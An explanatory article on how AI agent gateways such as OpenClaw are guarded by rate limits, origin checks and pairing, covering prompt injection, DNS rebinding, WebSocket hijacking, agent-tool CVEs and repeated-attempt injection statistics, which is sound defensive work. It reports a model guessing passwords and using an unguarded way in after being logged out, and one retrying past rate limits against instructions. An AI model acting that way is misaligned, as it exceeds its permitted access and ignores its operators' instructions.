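# Rate limits and trusted-origin exemptions as safeguards for AI agents

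## Agent gateways and the rules that guard them

A rate limit caps how many requests or failed attempts a caller may make in a given time. A trusted-origin exemption relaxes or skips a security check for callers from an approved place, such as the same computer or a named website. Web developers have long used both, and they now also help control who may give instructions to AI agents, programs in which a language model runs commands, edits files and sends messages on a person's behalf. An agent on a laptop receives instructions over network connections, even when they come from the same laptop, so it needs a way to distinguish its owner from anyone else who can open a connection.

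### The parts of a local agent

The language model usually runs on a provider's servers and produces only text. Software on the owner's machine turns that text into action. The central part of this software is the agent gateway, a server program that receives commands for the agent, checks who sent them and passes them on. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, serves as the example here because its developers publish the gateway's rules and default settings in enough detail.

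According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each machine runs one gateway, which stays up permanently and holds the agent's connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other messaging services. By default, it listens for its own clients at 127.0.0.1, port 18789. Traffic to this address, called the loopback address or localhost, never leaves the machine.

Programs connect to the gateway in one of two roles. Operators send instructions, and they include the command line, the companion app on a Mac, a web dashboard, and the owner's own scripts. Nodes give the agent access to a device's functions, such as a phone's camera and location or a second computer's ability to run commands. Both roles connect over a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open so that either side can send data at any time. Web pages can use WebSockets too, which is how the dashboard, a web page served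 by the gateway, connects.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) calls the component behind the gateway the agent runtime. The runtime splits a request into steps, uses the model to choose the next action, and calls tools. Some tools come with the agent, and others are add-ons that the owner installs. Many agents also reach tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

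The gateway is worth attacking because of its tools. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, reach network services and send messages to anyone on the channels it has access to. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, is available, but OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* lists it as off by default, so commands run directly on the gateway's machine without a prompt to the owner. A caller whose command the gateway accepts can therefore do roughly whatever the owner's user account can do.

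### One command, from terminal to action

Suppose the owner uses a terminal on the laptop to ask the agent to rename the photos in a folder. The command-line client opens a WebSocket to 127.0.0.1, and the gateway begins its checks.

**Network address.** Because the gateway listens only on loopback, a machine elsewhere on the network cannot open this connection. The gateway also notes the caller's address, since several later rules are less strict for local callers. Some owners put a reverse proxy, a server that receives outside requests and passes them on, in front of the gateway. If the proxy runs on the same laptop, every outside request reaches the gateway from 127.0.0.1 and appears to be local. Proxies therefore usually add a forwarding header, such as X-Forwarded-For, with the original caller's address. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway-owned pairing*, the gateway counts a connection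 as local only if it comes from loopback and no forwarding header points to another machine. The photo request carries no such header, so it counts as local.

An **origin** is the scheme, host and port from which a browser loaded a page, for example http://127.0.0.1:18789 for the dashboard. When a page opens a WebSocket, the browser sends the page's origin to the server in the Origin header. The gateway can compare that value with an allowlist, a list of approved callers, and refuse any others. OpenClaw's *Configuration* includes a setting for this list, which owners must fill in if they serve the dashboard from a public address. The photo request came from the command line, which has no page and so no page origin to check. The check would have applied if the owner had typed the same request into the dashboard.

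**Secret.** The gateway now sends a challenge containing a nonce, a value that it uses only once. The client must reply with a connection request. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* specifies that this request contains the role the client is requesting, the permissions it is requesting within that role, the shared secret, and a device identity with a signature over the nonce. The secret is either a token (a long random string) or a password. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the setup procedure generates a token by default, even for a gateway that only local programs can reach. An owner can choose a password instead, but passwords that people choose are easier to guess than randomly generated tokens.

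**Attempt count.** The gateway records a failure if the secret is wrong. According to OpenClaw's *Rate limiting*, ten failures within 60 seconds trigger a five-minute lockout by default. The limiter counts failures under a rate-limit key, which here combines the caller's network address with the kind of credential. A client that sends no credential does not count toward the limit. The limit would hardly matter for the photo request even if the owner had mistyped the password, because loopback callers are exempt from the lockout and face growing delays after failures instead. A separate cap of 128 unauthenticated connections per address does apply to loopback.

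**Device pairing.** Pairing is how a gateway authorizes a new device or program to give it commands. Each client holds a cryptographic key pair and signs the nonce with its private key, which shows the gateway that the client has the key without revealing it. When an unfamiliar phone asks to join as a node, the gateway stores a pending request for the owner to approve or reject. The request expires after five minutes if nobody answers. By default, the gateway automatically approves new devices that connect directly over loopback, so the command-line client doesn't have to wait. The gateway then issues a device token that the client can present next time. A connection over the home network, or over a private network such as Tailscale, still needs the owner's approval, even if it comes from the machine running the gateway.

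Once admitted, the client sends its request. The gateway checks that the client's permissions cover it, acknowledges it with a run number and passes it to the runtime. The model proposes a shell command, the runtime executes it, and the output streams back to the terminal. Owners can also require approval for each shell command. This is the only check in the sequence that covers what the command does, and it is off by default. When it is on, the gateway binds each approval to the exact command and working directory, and on a node it refuses to run a command that has changed since it was approved.

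### Place and count against proof of identity

These checks rely on quite different evidence. A network address and an origin show where a request comes from. An attempt count shows how often the caller has tried recently. A secret or a signature shows that the caller has something only the owner's programs should have, which is the closest a gateway gets to proof of identity. The table lists who besides the owner could pass each check.

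| Check | What the gateway examines | Who else could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The other end of the connection | Any program on the laptop, including a browser that is showing a stranger's page |
| Origin | The Origin header | A script inside an approved page; any program other than a browser, since it can write the header as it likes |
| Attempt count | Recent failures under the caller's key | Anyone who has rarely failed, or whose failures the limiter does not count |
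| Shared secret | The token or password | Anyone who has copied or guessed it |
| Device key | A signature over a fresh nonce | Anyone who has copied the private key; at first contact, anyone whose new key the gateway approves automatically |

The last row shows that a strong check can be only as reliable as a weaker one it depends on. The signature is cryptographically sound, but it only shows that the device is the same one as before. Whether the gateway should have accepted that device in the first place depends on the pairing step, which for local callers amounts to checking the network address. Rate limits only slow down guessing and don't verify the caller, so their value similarly depends on how easy the secret is to guess.

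The developers had reasons to exempt local callers. The command line, the companion app and the dashboard all connect over loopback, and a confirmation prompt for each new one would be a nuisance on a machine where the owner has just installed them. OpenClaw states that automatic pairing is for convenience on the same machine. It also states that it exempts loopback from lockouts so that local command-line sessions are not locked out. All local programs share the address 127.0.0.1, so a limiter that counts by address counts their attempts together. Without the exemption, a forgotten script that keeps retrying an old password would lock the owner out of the agent for five minutes at a time, and a hostile program could do the same on purpose.

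There is also a fairly good security argument for the exemptions. A malicious program that already runs under the owner's account can often read the gateway's configuration folder, including the token, so limiting its guesses would protect very little. OpenClaw tells owners to treat anyone who can modify that folder as a trusted operator.

The argument fails for the browser, because its connections to 127.0.0.1 look local but the code that opens them may come from any website. That code cannot read the configuration folder, so the exemption gives a web page something it did not already have. Under OpenClaw's current rules, a WebSocket connection with an Origin header never gets the loopback exemption from the lockout. The gateway counts that connection's failures under the page's origin, so a hostile page uses up its own allowance and not the owner's. Owners cannot switch this rule off, but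 they can turn off the general loopback exemption and automatic local pairing, which are both on by default.

### Who might attack, and with what

Four kinds of attacker matter for these rules, and they start from different positions.

JavaScript on a website the user visits can reach the gateway from the user's browser. Oasis Security, a company that studies how software agents authenticate, explains in *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) that browsers did not apply to WebSockets the cross-origin restrictions they place on ordinary web requests, so a page from anywhere could open a WebSocket to localhost. The user sees nothing and doesn't need to click on anything. The page starts without the secret or an approved device, and the browser keeps it away from the user's files. Its only advantage is that it connects from the user's own machine. Oasis Security traced the problem to the assumption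 that local access is trustworthy.

A remote caller has no such advantage, and with the default settings it cannot reach the gateway's port. The gateway becomes reachable if the owner makes it listen on the local network or puts a reverse proxy in front of it, and OpenClaw's *Security* warns that the project's container images (packaged copies for servers) listen on an exposed address by default. The remote caller can then try secrets, under the ordinary limit of ten failures a minute, but would still need the owner to approve a new device. The messaging channels offer another way in, because anyone who knows the agent's number can write to it. Most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and hold the message back from the agent until the owner approves the sender.

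The third attacker uses prompt injection and never connects to the gateway. Prompt injection means planting text in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows it as an instruction. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising a web page and finds hidden text telling it to disclose what else it knows. The attacker has no credentials and can only hope that the agent will read the page, file or email. But the agent has already passed every check, and if it obeys, it acts with its owner's authority. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority for them.

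Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 hostile test cases against OpenClaw and five related products. Attacks that gather information, such as probing the network or listing accounts, succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. The model made a large difference. OpenClaw let through none of the attempts to send data out when it ran on GPT-5.4-Mini, but 20% when it ran on Kimi-K2.5. The tests cover hostile instructions in general, so they don't directly measure how often an agent would obey planted text, but they suggest that owners should not count on the model to refuse. OpenClaw's developers agree, and advise owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model. They count prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it gets past a policy, an authentication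 check or a sandbox.

The last attacker is another browser extension, which matters mainly for agents that are themselves extensions and take commands from approved websites. Extensions are small programs that users add to a browser, and many have permission to run scripts inside the pages the user opens. The attacking extension starts with the permissions the user granted it and none of the agent's. But if those permissions cover a website on the agent's allowlist, the extension can run a script inside that site's page, and a check that looks only at the origin cannot distinguish the script's messages from the site's own.

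## What a rate limit can and cannot hold back

A rate limit only slows guessing, so its value depends on how many attempts it allows in a given time and how many an attacker needs.

### Three ways to count

Suppose the cap is 20 attempts a minute for each rate-limit key. The simplest way to enforce it is a fixed window. The limiter counts attempts for each key, refuses more once the count reaches 20, and resets the count to zero when the next minute begins. But a caller can make 20 attempts at 12:00:59 and 20 more at 12:01:00, just after the reset, for a total of 40 in about a second without breaking the rule.

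A sliding window closes this gap by counting attempts over the last 60 seconds. The limiter stores a timestamp for each attempt, discards those older than 60 seconds, and refuses a new attempt if 20 remain. Storing up to 20 timestamps for every key uses memory, so busy services often keep two counters, one for the previous minute and one for the current minute, and estimate the total. Fifteen seconds into a minute, the last 60 seconds still include three quarters of the previous minute. If the caller made 16 attempts in the previous minute and 6 in this one, the estimate is 6 + 0.75 × 16 = 18, and the limiter allows another attempt.

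The token bucket works differently. (Its tokens are just units of allowance and have nothing to do with the secret token of a gateway.) Each key has a bucket that holds at most B tokens and refills at r tokens a second, and each attempt costs one token. When an attempt arrives Δt seconds after the previous one, the limiter first updates the number of tokens, T:

T ← min(B, T + r × Δt)

If T is at least 1, the limiter subtracts 1 from T and allows the attempt; otherwise it refuses. With B = 20 and r = 1/3, a caller can make 20 attempts at once and then one every three seconds. Over any period of t seconds, the bucket allows at most B + r × t attempts. A caller that uses every available attempt therefore gets 40 in the first minute and 20 in each minute after that.

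The methods differ mainly in the bursts they allow. Over hours or days they all allow about 20 attempts a minute, and this long-run rate is what matters for guessing a secret. A lockout lowers the rate further. OpenClaw's default locks a caller out for five minutes after ten failures, which limits an attacker to about two guesses a minute.

### How long a secret lasts

Suppose the secret is one of N equally likely values and the attacker never repeats a guess. The first guess misses with probability (N − 1)/N. If it does, the second misses with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance that all n guesses miss is the product of these n fractions, which simplifies to (N − n)/N. The chance of success within n guesses is therefore n/N.

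People do not choose passwords evenly. Let p₁ be the share of people who use the commonest password, p₂ the share who use the next commonest, and so on. An attacker who knows nothing else about the owner does best to try them in that order. The owner has only one password, so the chances simply add up:

P(n) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If a secret is chosen uniformly at random from N possibilities, n different guesses will include it with probability n/N. People choose some passwords more often than others, so an attacker can try the most common ones first. These early guesses are the most likely to succeed, and a rate limit still allows them.

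Two rates illustrate how much a limiter can slow a caller. The first is 20 attempts a minute, the intended limit for one of OpenClaw's login checks according to OSV's *GHSA-5847-rm3g-23mw* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. The second is 300 attempts a second, which represents a caller that no limiter slows, such as a program on the same machine under a loopback exemption.

| Secret | Values to try | At 20 a minute | At 300 a second |
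|---|---|---|---|
| Password on a list of common ones | 10,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 33 seconds |
| Six-digit code | 1,000,000 | 35 days | 56 minutes |
| Random 128-bit token | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10³¹ years | 4 × 10²⁸ years |

These are the times for trying every value. On average, an attacker finds a random code after trying half the values, and finds a common password sooner if the list starts with the most popular ones. If the owner's password is not among the 10,000 on the list, the attack fails at either rate.

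The second rate is 900 times the first. At the faster rate, an attack on a weak password fits into a short visit to a web page, while at the slower rate it has to run all night, which gives the owner some chance of noticing it. But the limit only delays the attack, and the attacker still guesses a password from the list by morning. Neither rate matters for the random token, because a year at 300 guesses a second comes to about 9.5 billion guesses, with less than a 1 in 10²⁸ chance that one of them is right. A rate limit therefore protects only weak secrets, and an owner with a generated token would lose practically no protection against guessing if the limiter failed altogether.

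The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the login rules for federal services, also makes the requirement depend on the strength of the secret. Under its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a service that sends a login code to someone's phone must limit failed attempts if the code is shorter than 64 bits. A six-digit code has only about 20 bits. Trying every 64-bit value at 300 a second would take nearly two billion years.

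Under the same rules, such codes must also expire within ten minutes. In that time an attacker can make 200 guesses at the slower rate, with a 0.02% chance of finding the code, or 180,000 at the faster rate, with an 18% chance. The attacker could then request a new code and start again, and after four codes the chance of at least one correct guess at the faster rate would be about 55%. NIST prevents this by forbidding services to reset the count of failed guesses when they issue a new code.

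For passwords, NIST combines the rate limit with a blocklist of common and leaked passwords that the service must reject. In the sum above, the blocklist removes the largest terms and the limit caps the number of terms. NIST advises making the list long enough to cover the guesses an attacker could make before reaching the limit, and considers a very long list of little extra use.

AI agents sometimes do this kind of guessing. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 report on its tests of the model, describes an evaluation in which a service accidentally logged out an unfinished version of the model. The model tried common passwords, then found another way in that someone had left open. A limit on failed logins could have slowed the guessing, but it would not have closed the other way in.

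### What a strict limit costs the owner

NIST's general rule caps the total number of failed attempts, not their pace. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), in the part known as SP 800-63B, allow a service to accept at most 100 consecutive failures with one credential on one account. The service must then disable the credential until the owner registers it again. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering accounts, and agencies may set a lower number. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a fixed six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A cap of 20 attempts a minute does not meet NIST's rule by itself, because an attacker could reach 100 failures in five minutes and continue.

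The rule has a gap because it counts only consecutive failures, and NIST recommends that a successful login reset the count. If the owner logs in every day, an attacker could make 99 guesses between logins without disabling the password. That adds up to about 36,000 guesses a year, enough to go through the list of 10,000 more than three times.

A strict cap also lets anyone who can reach the login page lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. The lower the cap, the fewer attempts this takes. ARIN, the registry that hands out internet addresses in North America, locked accounts after five failures. *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020) records an anonymous user's request that ARIN move closer to NIST's limit of 100 and add measures to make it harder for attackers to lock people out. CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reproduces a different NIST standard, notes that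 most automatic lockouts are temporary because of this risk.

Temporary lockouts inconvenience the account owner less but allow more guesses over time. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of an older checklist for web applications, allows up to 100 failures an hour on one account. At that rate, an attacker can try the 10,000 passwords in just over four days and every six-digit code in about 14 months.

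NIST suggests some measures a service can use before the final cap is reached. The service can ask the caller to solve a puzzle that is hard for automated programs, or consider whether the attempt comes from the owner's usual address. It can also make the caller wait after each failure, for a time that grows from perhaps 30 seconds to an hour. If the wait doubled each time up to that maximum, an owner who mistyped twice would wait 90 seconds in total, while an attacker would need nearly four days to make 100 attempts. But if the limiter counts failures by account, the owner may have to wait an hour because of an attacker's failures.

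Agents can hit these limits even without an attacker. In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports rare cases in which the model kept retrying after a server returned "Too Many Requests", despite instructions not to. An agent that kept retrying an outdated password could lock its user out.

The protection a rate limit gives therefore depends on its key. If the limiter counts failures by account, an attacker cannot get extra guesses by changing address, but any stranger can use up the allowance and lock the owner out. If it counts by the caller's address, a stranger's failures do not affect the owner, but an attacker gets a new allowance with every new address.

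### Many accounts, many allowances

An attacker with k identities, each allowed L attempts a minute, can make k × L attempts a minute. With 900 addresses, each allowed 20 attempts a minute, the attacker can make 300 attempts a second and try a list of 10,000 passwords in 33 seconds.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this method being used on a large scale, although the callers wanted the model's answers rather than a password. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms do not allow competitors to distill Claude. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese AI laboratories of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which together made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million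 to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

By these figures, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted or what limits each account had, so it is unclear how close the accounts came to their caps. But a few hundred exchanges is not much for a paying customer, and a cap low enough to stop the campaigns would probably also have restricted many ordinary users.

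Banning accounts had limited effect because, according to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from resellers who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic found the campaigns by linking accounts through network addresses, request details, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts and tightened checks on applicants to the programmes that the resellers exploited most, such as those for education and start-ups. Both measures make extra identities harder to obtain or use, which a lower cap per account would not do. The attribution to the three laboratories is Anthropic's own, though it says other companies corroborated parts of it.

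A personal agent gateway has only one owner, so it could count all callers' failures together, which a service with millions of customers cannot do. An attacker would then gain nothing by using more addresses. The drawback is again that any caller who can reach the gateway could lock the owner out.

### Repeated tries against a model

A password check gives the same answer to the same guess every time. A language model may refuse a planted instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

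1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model independently has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure is 18% after ten attempts and 87% after 100. When the number of attempts multiplied by the failure rate is small, the chance of at least one failure is close to that product, so halving the number of attempts helps about as much as halving the model's failure rate.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security flaws, has measured how often prompt injection succeeds over repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its results for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. These figures are probably too high, because Anthropic and Gray Swan later corrected grading errors in the benchmark. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 puts Opus 4.5 at 16.5%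 after 100 attempts. Anthropic reports that the figure for Opus 4.8 was 9.6% when the model reasoned at length before answering and 14.4% when it did not.

By then the benchmark had become too easy to show differences between the best models, and the Opus 5 card uses a newer one. Gray Swan built it with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. The card also covers tests with 200 attempts per scenario, in which an automated attacker tried to mislead Opus 5 while it wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The table compares these measurements with the formula.

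| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark before correction | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark before correction | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
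| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

Repetition helps the attacker in every row, but less than the formula predicts, and far less in the last row. The attempts are not independent, because scenarios differ in difficulty. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Roughly one attempt in 13 worked in that scenario, while none of the 200 attempts in each of the others did. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ flattens as p rises, so applying the formula to the average success rate gives a higher result than applying it to each scenario and then averaging. But the average greatly understates the risk for someone whose agent works in the weak scenario, where at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

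Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. A person who studies each refusal and rewrites the planted text may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so p rises as the attempts continue. But Anthropic points out that attackers outside a laboratory usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The formula is best treated as a rough guide. Many models also have little published data to check it against. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, the news site VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave only one prompt-injection score for GPT-5.5, and that Google published none for its Gemini 3 models.

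A login rate limit does not count prompt injection attempts, because a failed injection does not produce a failed login. To cap these attempts, a developer would have to detect them first or limit how much outside material the agent reads.

Even that would not help against an attacker who spreads the attempts over many victims. As Anthropic notes, one piece of text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents each read the page once and the text works 0.2% of the time, about 20 of them would follow it, even though each agent faced only one attempt.

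### Harm in a single request

Some attacks need only one successful request. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent read an API key, the secret a program uses to log in to an online service, and then open a web address with the key added to it. The key is perhaps a few dozen characters long, so it fits in one request, and even a limit of one request an hour would let it through. The attacker can then use the key from another machine, and a limiter that counts failed attempts would not stop this because the key is valid.

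Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act on the user's behalf, as an agent such as OpenClaw can. Deleting a folder or sending a confidential document to a stranger takes only a single request.

A cap is more useful when the harm grows with the number of requests, as it does when an agent sends spam, runs up a bill or copies a large database one record at a time. The worst case is the number of requests allowed multiplied by the most harm one request can do, so the harm per request needs a limit too. A cap of ten payments a day limits the daily loss to 500 dollars if no payment can exceed 50 dollars, but without a maximum per payment, the first one could empty the account.

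## How a web page reaches a program on the same computer

The main restriction on scripts in web pages is the same-origin policy, which lets a script read responses only from its own page's origin unless another server grants access. The policy prevents a forum page from reading the email open in another tab, but it does much less to prevent the page from sending requests to other origins.

### What a page may send

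Suppose a script on a forum page tries to send a request to a program listening on port 8000 of the visitor's laptop. If an ordinary link, image or form could have produced the same request, the browser sends it but withholds the response from the script. For other requests, such as those that carry data labelled as JSON, the browser first sends a preliminary request, called a preflight, and sends the real one only if the server's reply approves the page's origin.

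A local program may therefore receive a command from a page that cannot read the response. Many commands, such as deleting a file or starting a program, take effect when the request arrives, so the page does not need the response. Security engineers call this cross-site request forgery (CSRF). The preflight gives some protection to a program that accepts only commands labelled as JSON, but none to one that ignores the label, because the page can send the same data labelled as plain text.

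The page doesn't need to know the port in advance either, because it can try a range of ports and use errors and delays to judge which ones have a program listening. *Local Network Access Standard* (2026), van Ieperen's master's thesis testing browser defences against such requests, recounts earlier research on sites that contacted visitors' own computers in 2020. Seven of the ten most popular domains that did so belonged to eBay, which was apparently scanning ports for remote-control software as a sign of fraud.

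### Where the Origin check belongs

WebSockets get neither of these protections. The browser sends no preflight, and it passes every reply to the script. It does supply an accurate Origin header, but the server has to use it. The connection begins with an exchange called the handshake:

1. The script asks the browser for a WebSocket to port 8000 on 127.0.0.1, and the browser opens a network connection to that port.
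2. The browser sends an ordinary web request that asks the server to switch to the WebSocket protocol. The request includes a random key, the Host header (the host and port the script asked for) and the Origin header. The script cannot change either header.
3. The server decides whether to accept. It should compare the Origin header with its allowlist here, and answer with an error if the origin is not on it.
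4. If the server accepts, it replies with status code 101, "Switching Protocols", and a value that it calculates from the key.
5. The browser checks this value, and from then on both sides can send messages.

Messages after step 5 carry no Origin header, so a server that ignored the header in step 3 does not receive it again. The key exchange shows the browser that the server understood the request, but it does not authenticate the server, because the formula is public and any WebSocket server can apply it. It also gives the server no information about the caller.

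The program has to compare the whole origin with its allowlist. Van Ieperen describes a driver manager from the computer maker ASUS that checked only whether the caller's domain contained "driverhub.asus.com", so an attacker could pass the check with a longer domain name that began with that text. The allowlist also should not include "null", which is the origin of some pages, such as those in a restricted frame, because any site can create such a frame.

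A server also needs a rule for requests without an Origin header. Browsers always send the header when they open a WebSocket, so a WebSocket request without it comes from some other program, and the server can require a secret from that program. But browsers omit the header from some ordinary web requests, including most requests for images, so a server that accepts every ordinary request without one accepts some from hostile pages.

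### A hostname that changes its address

An origin contains a hostname rather than a network address, and the domain's owner decides which address that hostname leads to. DNS rebinding exploits this. Suppose an attacker owns attacker.example and serves a page from it on port 8000. The port is part of the origin, so the attacker uses the same one as the local program. When the victim opens the page, the browser looks up the address of attacker.example through the attacker's DNS server, which returns the address of the attacker's web server and marks the answer as valid for only a few seconds.

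The script waits until the DNS answer expires and then sends another request to attacker.example. The browser looks the name up again, the DNS server returns 127.0.0.1 this time, and the browser connects to the local program. The scheme, host and port are the same as before, so the browser treats the program's response as the page's own and lets the script read it. The browser also sends no preflight, so the script can send JSON.

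This attack is much older than AI agents. In 2017 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy used it against Transmission, a file-sharing program with a background process that accepted requests from the same computer. According to van Ieperen, a website could change the program's settings, including which command to run after each download.

The local program can detect the attack from the Host header. After the rebinding, the browser still sends "attacker.example:8000" in that header, because the hostname in the URL has not changed. A program meant only for local use can refuse any request whose Host header is not "localhost:8000" or "127.0.0.1:8000". The attacker controls which address attacker.example points to, but cannot register "localhost" as a domain. Requiring a secret also stops the attack, because the browser stores saved logins by hostname and will not attach those for localhost to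 a request for attacker.example.

An Origin check is less reliable here. The browser omits the Origin header when a page simply fetches data from its own origin, and after the rebinding it treats the local program as part of that origin. Some servers also accept any request whose Origin matches its Host header, and here both contain the attacker's domain name.

But a Host check cannot replace the Origin check, because a page that connects directly to 127.0.0.1 sends an acceptable Host header. The table shows what the program receives through each route.

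| Route from the attacker's page | Host header | Origin header | Can the script read the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request to 127.0.0.1 | 127.0.0.1:8000 | Attacker's origin, or none | Only if the program permits it |
| WebSocket to 127.0.0.1 | 127.0.0.1:8000 | Attacker's origin | Yes |
| Ordinary request after DNS rebinding | attacker.example:8000 | Attacker's origin, or none | Yes |
| Ordinary request to 0.0.0.0 | 0.0.0.0:8000 | Attacker's origin, or none | Only if the program permits it |

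The last route uses 0.0.0.0, an address that no machine has. Programs use it to listen on all of a computer's addresses at once, but on Linux and macOS a connection to 0.0.0.0 also reaches the computer itself. An attacker gains little from this if the browser already lets pages contact 127.0.0.1. It helps the attacker when a browser restricts 127.0.0.1 but its developers forget 0.0.0.0, as happened with an earlier restriction in Chrome. A strict Host check also refuses these requests.

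### The same gap in other agent tools

In February 2026, a website could take over the gateway of OpenClaw, an agent tool. The CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, includes three earlier cases of the same kind of problem in agent tools, each involving a different missing check.

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. It has a client that runs in the browser and a proxy on the developer's machine that runs commands to start the servers under test. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), versions below 0.14.1 had no authentication between the client and the proxy, so any request that reached the proxy could launch commands. The entry rates the flaw 9.4 out of 10, which is critical. Tenable, a security company that found the flaw, also calls it critical and counted more than 38,000 downloads of the tool a week.

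Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25442 · Unknown · Mcp Inspector* describes a forged request to 0.0.0.0, while van Ieperen lists the flaw as a case of DNS rebinding. Both attacks work against a proxy that doesn't require a secret, and the forged request is enough if the attacker only wants to run a command. Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596* dates the first report to Anthropic to 26 March 2025 and a second, independent report to 18 April. The public entry followed on 13 June, with instructions to upgrade to version 0.14.1.

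According to Datadog Security Labs, the extensions that connect Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to code editors ran WebSocket servers on the user's machine. Any page the user visited could connect to these servers. NIST's *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) classifies the flaw as missing Origin validation, the check that belongs in step 3 of the handshake.

According to Debian's *CVE-2025-52882*, a page attacking Visual Studio Code or an editor derived from it could read any file, see which files were open and follow what the user selected. It could run code only if the user had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt. The flaw affected versions 0.2.116 to 1.0.23 of the Visual Studio Code extension and 0.1.1 to 0.1.8 of the JetBrains one. GitLab's advisory recommends updating to 1.0.24 and 0.1.9, respectively. Anthropic withdrew the vulnerable versions and made the Visual Studio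 Code extension update itself, but Datadog warned that users still had to restart it. OSV's *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) rates the flaw's severity as high, with a score of 8.8.

The third case concerns software kits that developers use to build MCP servers. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) covers the official kit for TypeScript, a programming language. The kit included protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default before version 1.24.0. A server was vulnerable if it ran on localhost over HTTP without authentication and its developer had not turned the protection on. The Python kit had the same default before version 1.23.0 (CVE-2025-66416). Servers that exchange data with the agent directly, without a network port, were not at risk.

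OSV scores the TypeScript flaw at 7.6, lower than the other two. The score is based on the assumption that the flaw harms no systems beyond the vulnerable server, which is debatable for software whose purpose is to connect agents to other systems. A flaw in a kit is harder to remove than one in a finished product, because each developer has to update the kit and publish a new version of the server, and the person who runs the server may not know which kit it contains.

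### The browsers' permission prompt

Browser developers have tried to protect local programs that lack these checks. In Chrome's first attempt, Private Network Access, the browser sent a preflight request before a public website's request could go through, and the local program had to approve it. Google paused the project because too many existing sites and devices had trouble with it. Its successor, Local Network Access, prompts the user for permission instead.

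WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft standard from a community group for new web features, divides addresses into loopback, local (the home or office network) and public. When a page from a public address tries to reach a loopback or local one, the browser asks the user for permission and blocks the request if the user refuses. The browser checks the address it actually connects to, and checks again for each new connection, so changing the address behind a hostname does not evade the check. The draft also counts 0.0.0.0 as loopback, and Chrome showed the prompt when van Ieperen tried that address.

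Only pages loaded securely, normally over HTTPS, may ask for the permission. A DNS rebinding page normally uses plain HTTP, because the local program has no certificate for the attacker's domain. Under the draft, the browser therefore blocks the page's request to the local program without prompting the user.

Chrome's first prompt was for permission to "Look for and connect to any device on your local network", according to the University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission*. Few people would have guessed that this included an agent on their own laptop. QZ, which makes a program that websites use for printing, shows a newer prompt with separate wording for "other apps and services on this device". MDN's *Local network access*, a reference page for web developers, also lists separate permissions for loopback and the local network.

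| Browser | Prompt on by default since | WebSockets covered since |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 142 (October 2025) | 147 (April 2026) |
| Edge | 143 | 147, with other browsers built on Chrome's engine |
| Firefox for desktop | 153 (July 2026) | 154 (August 2026) |

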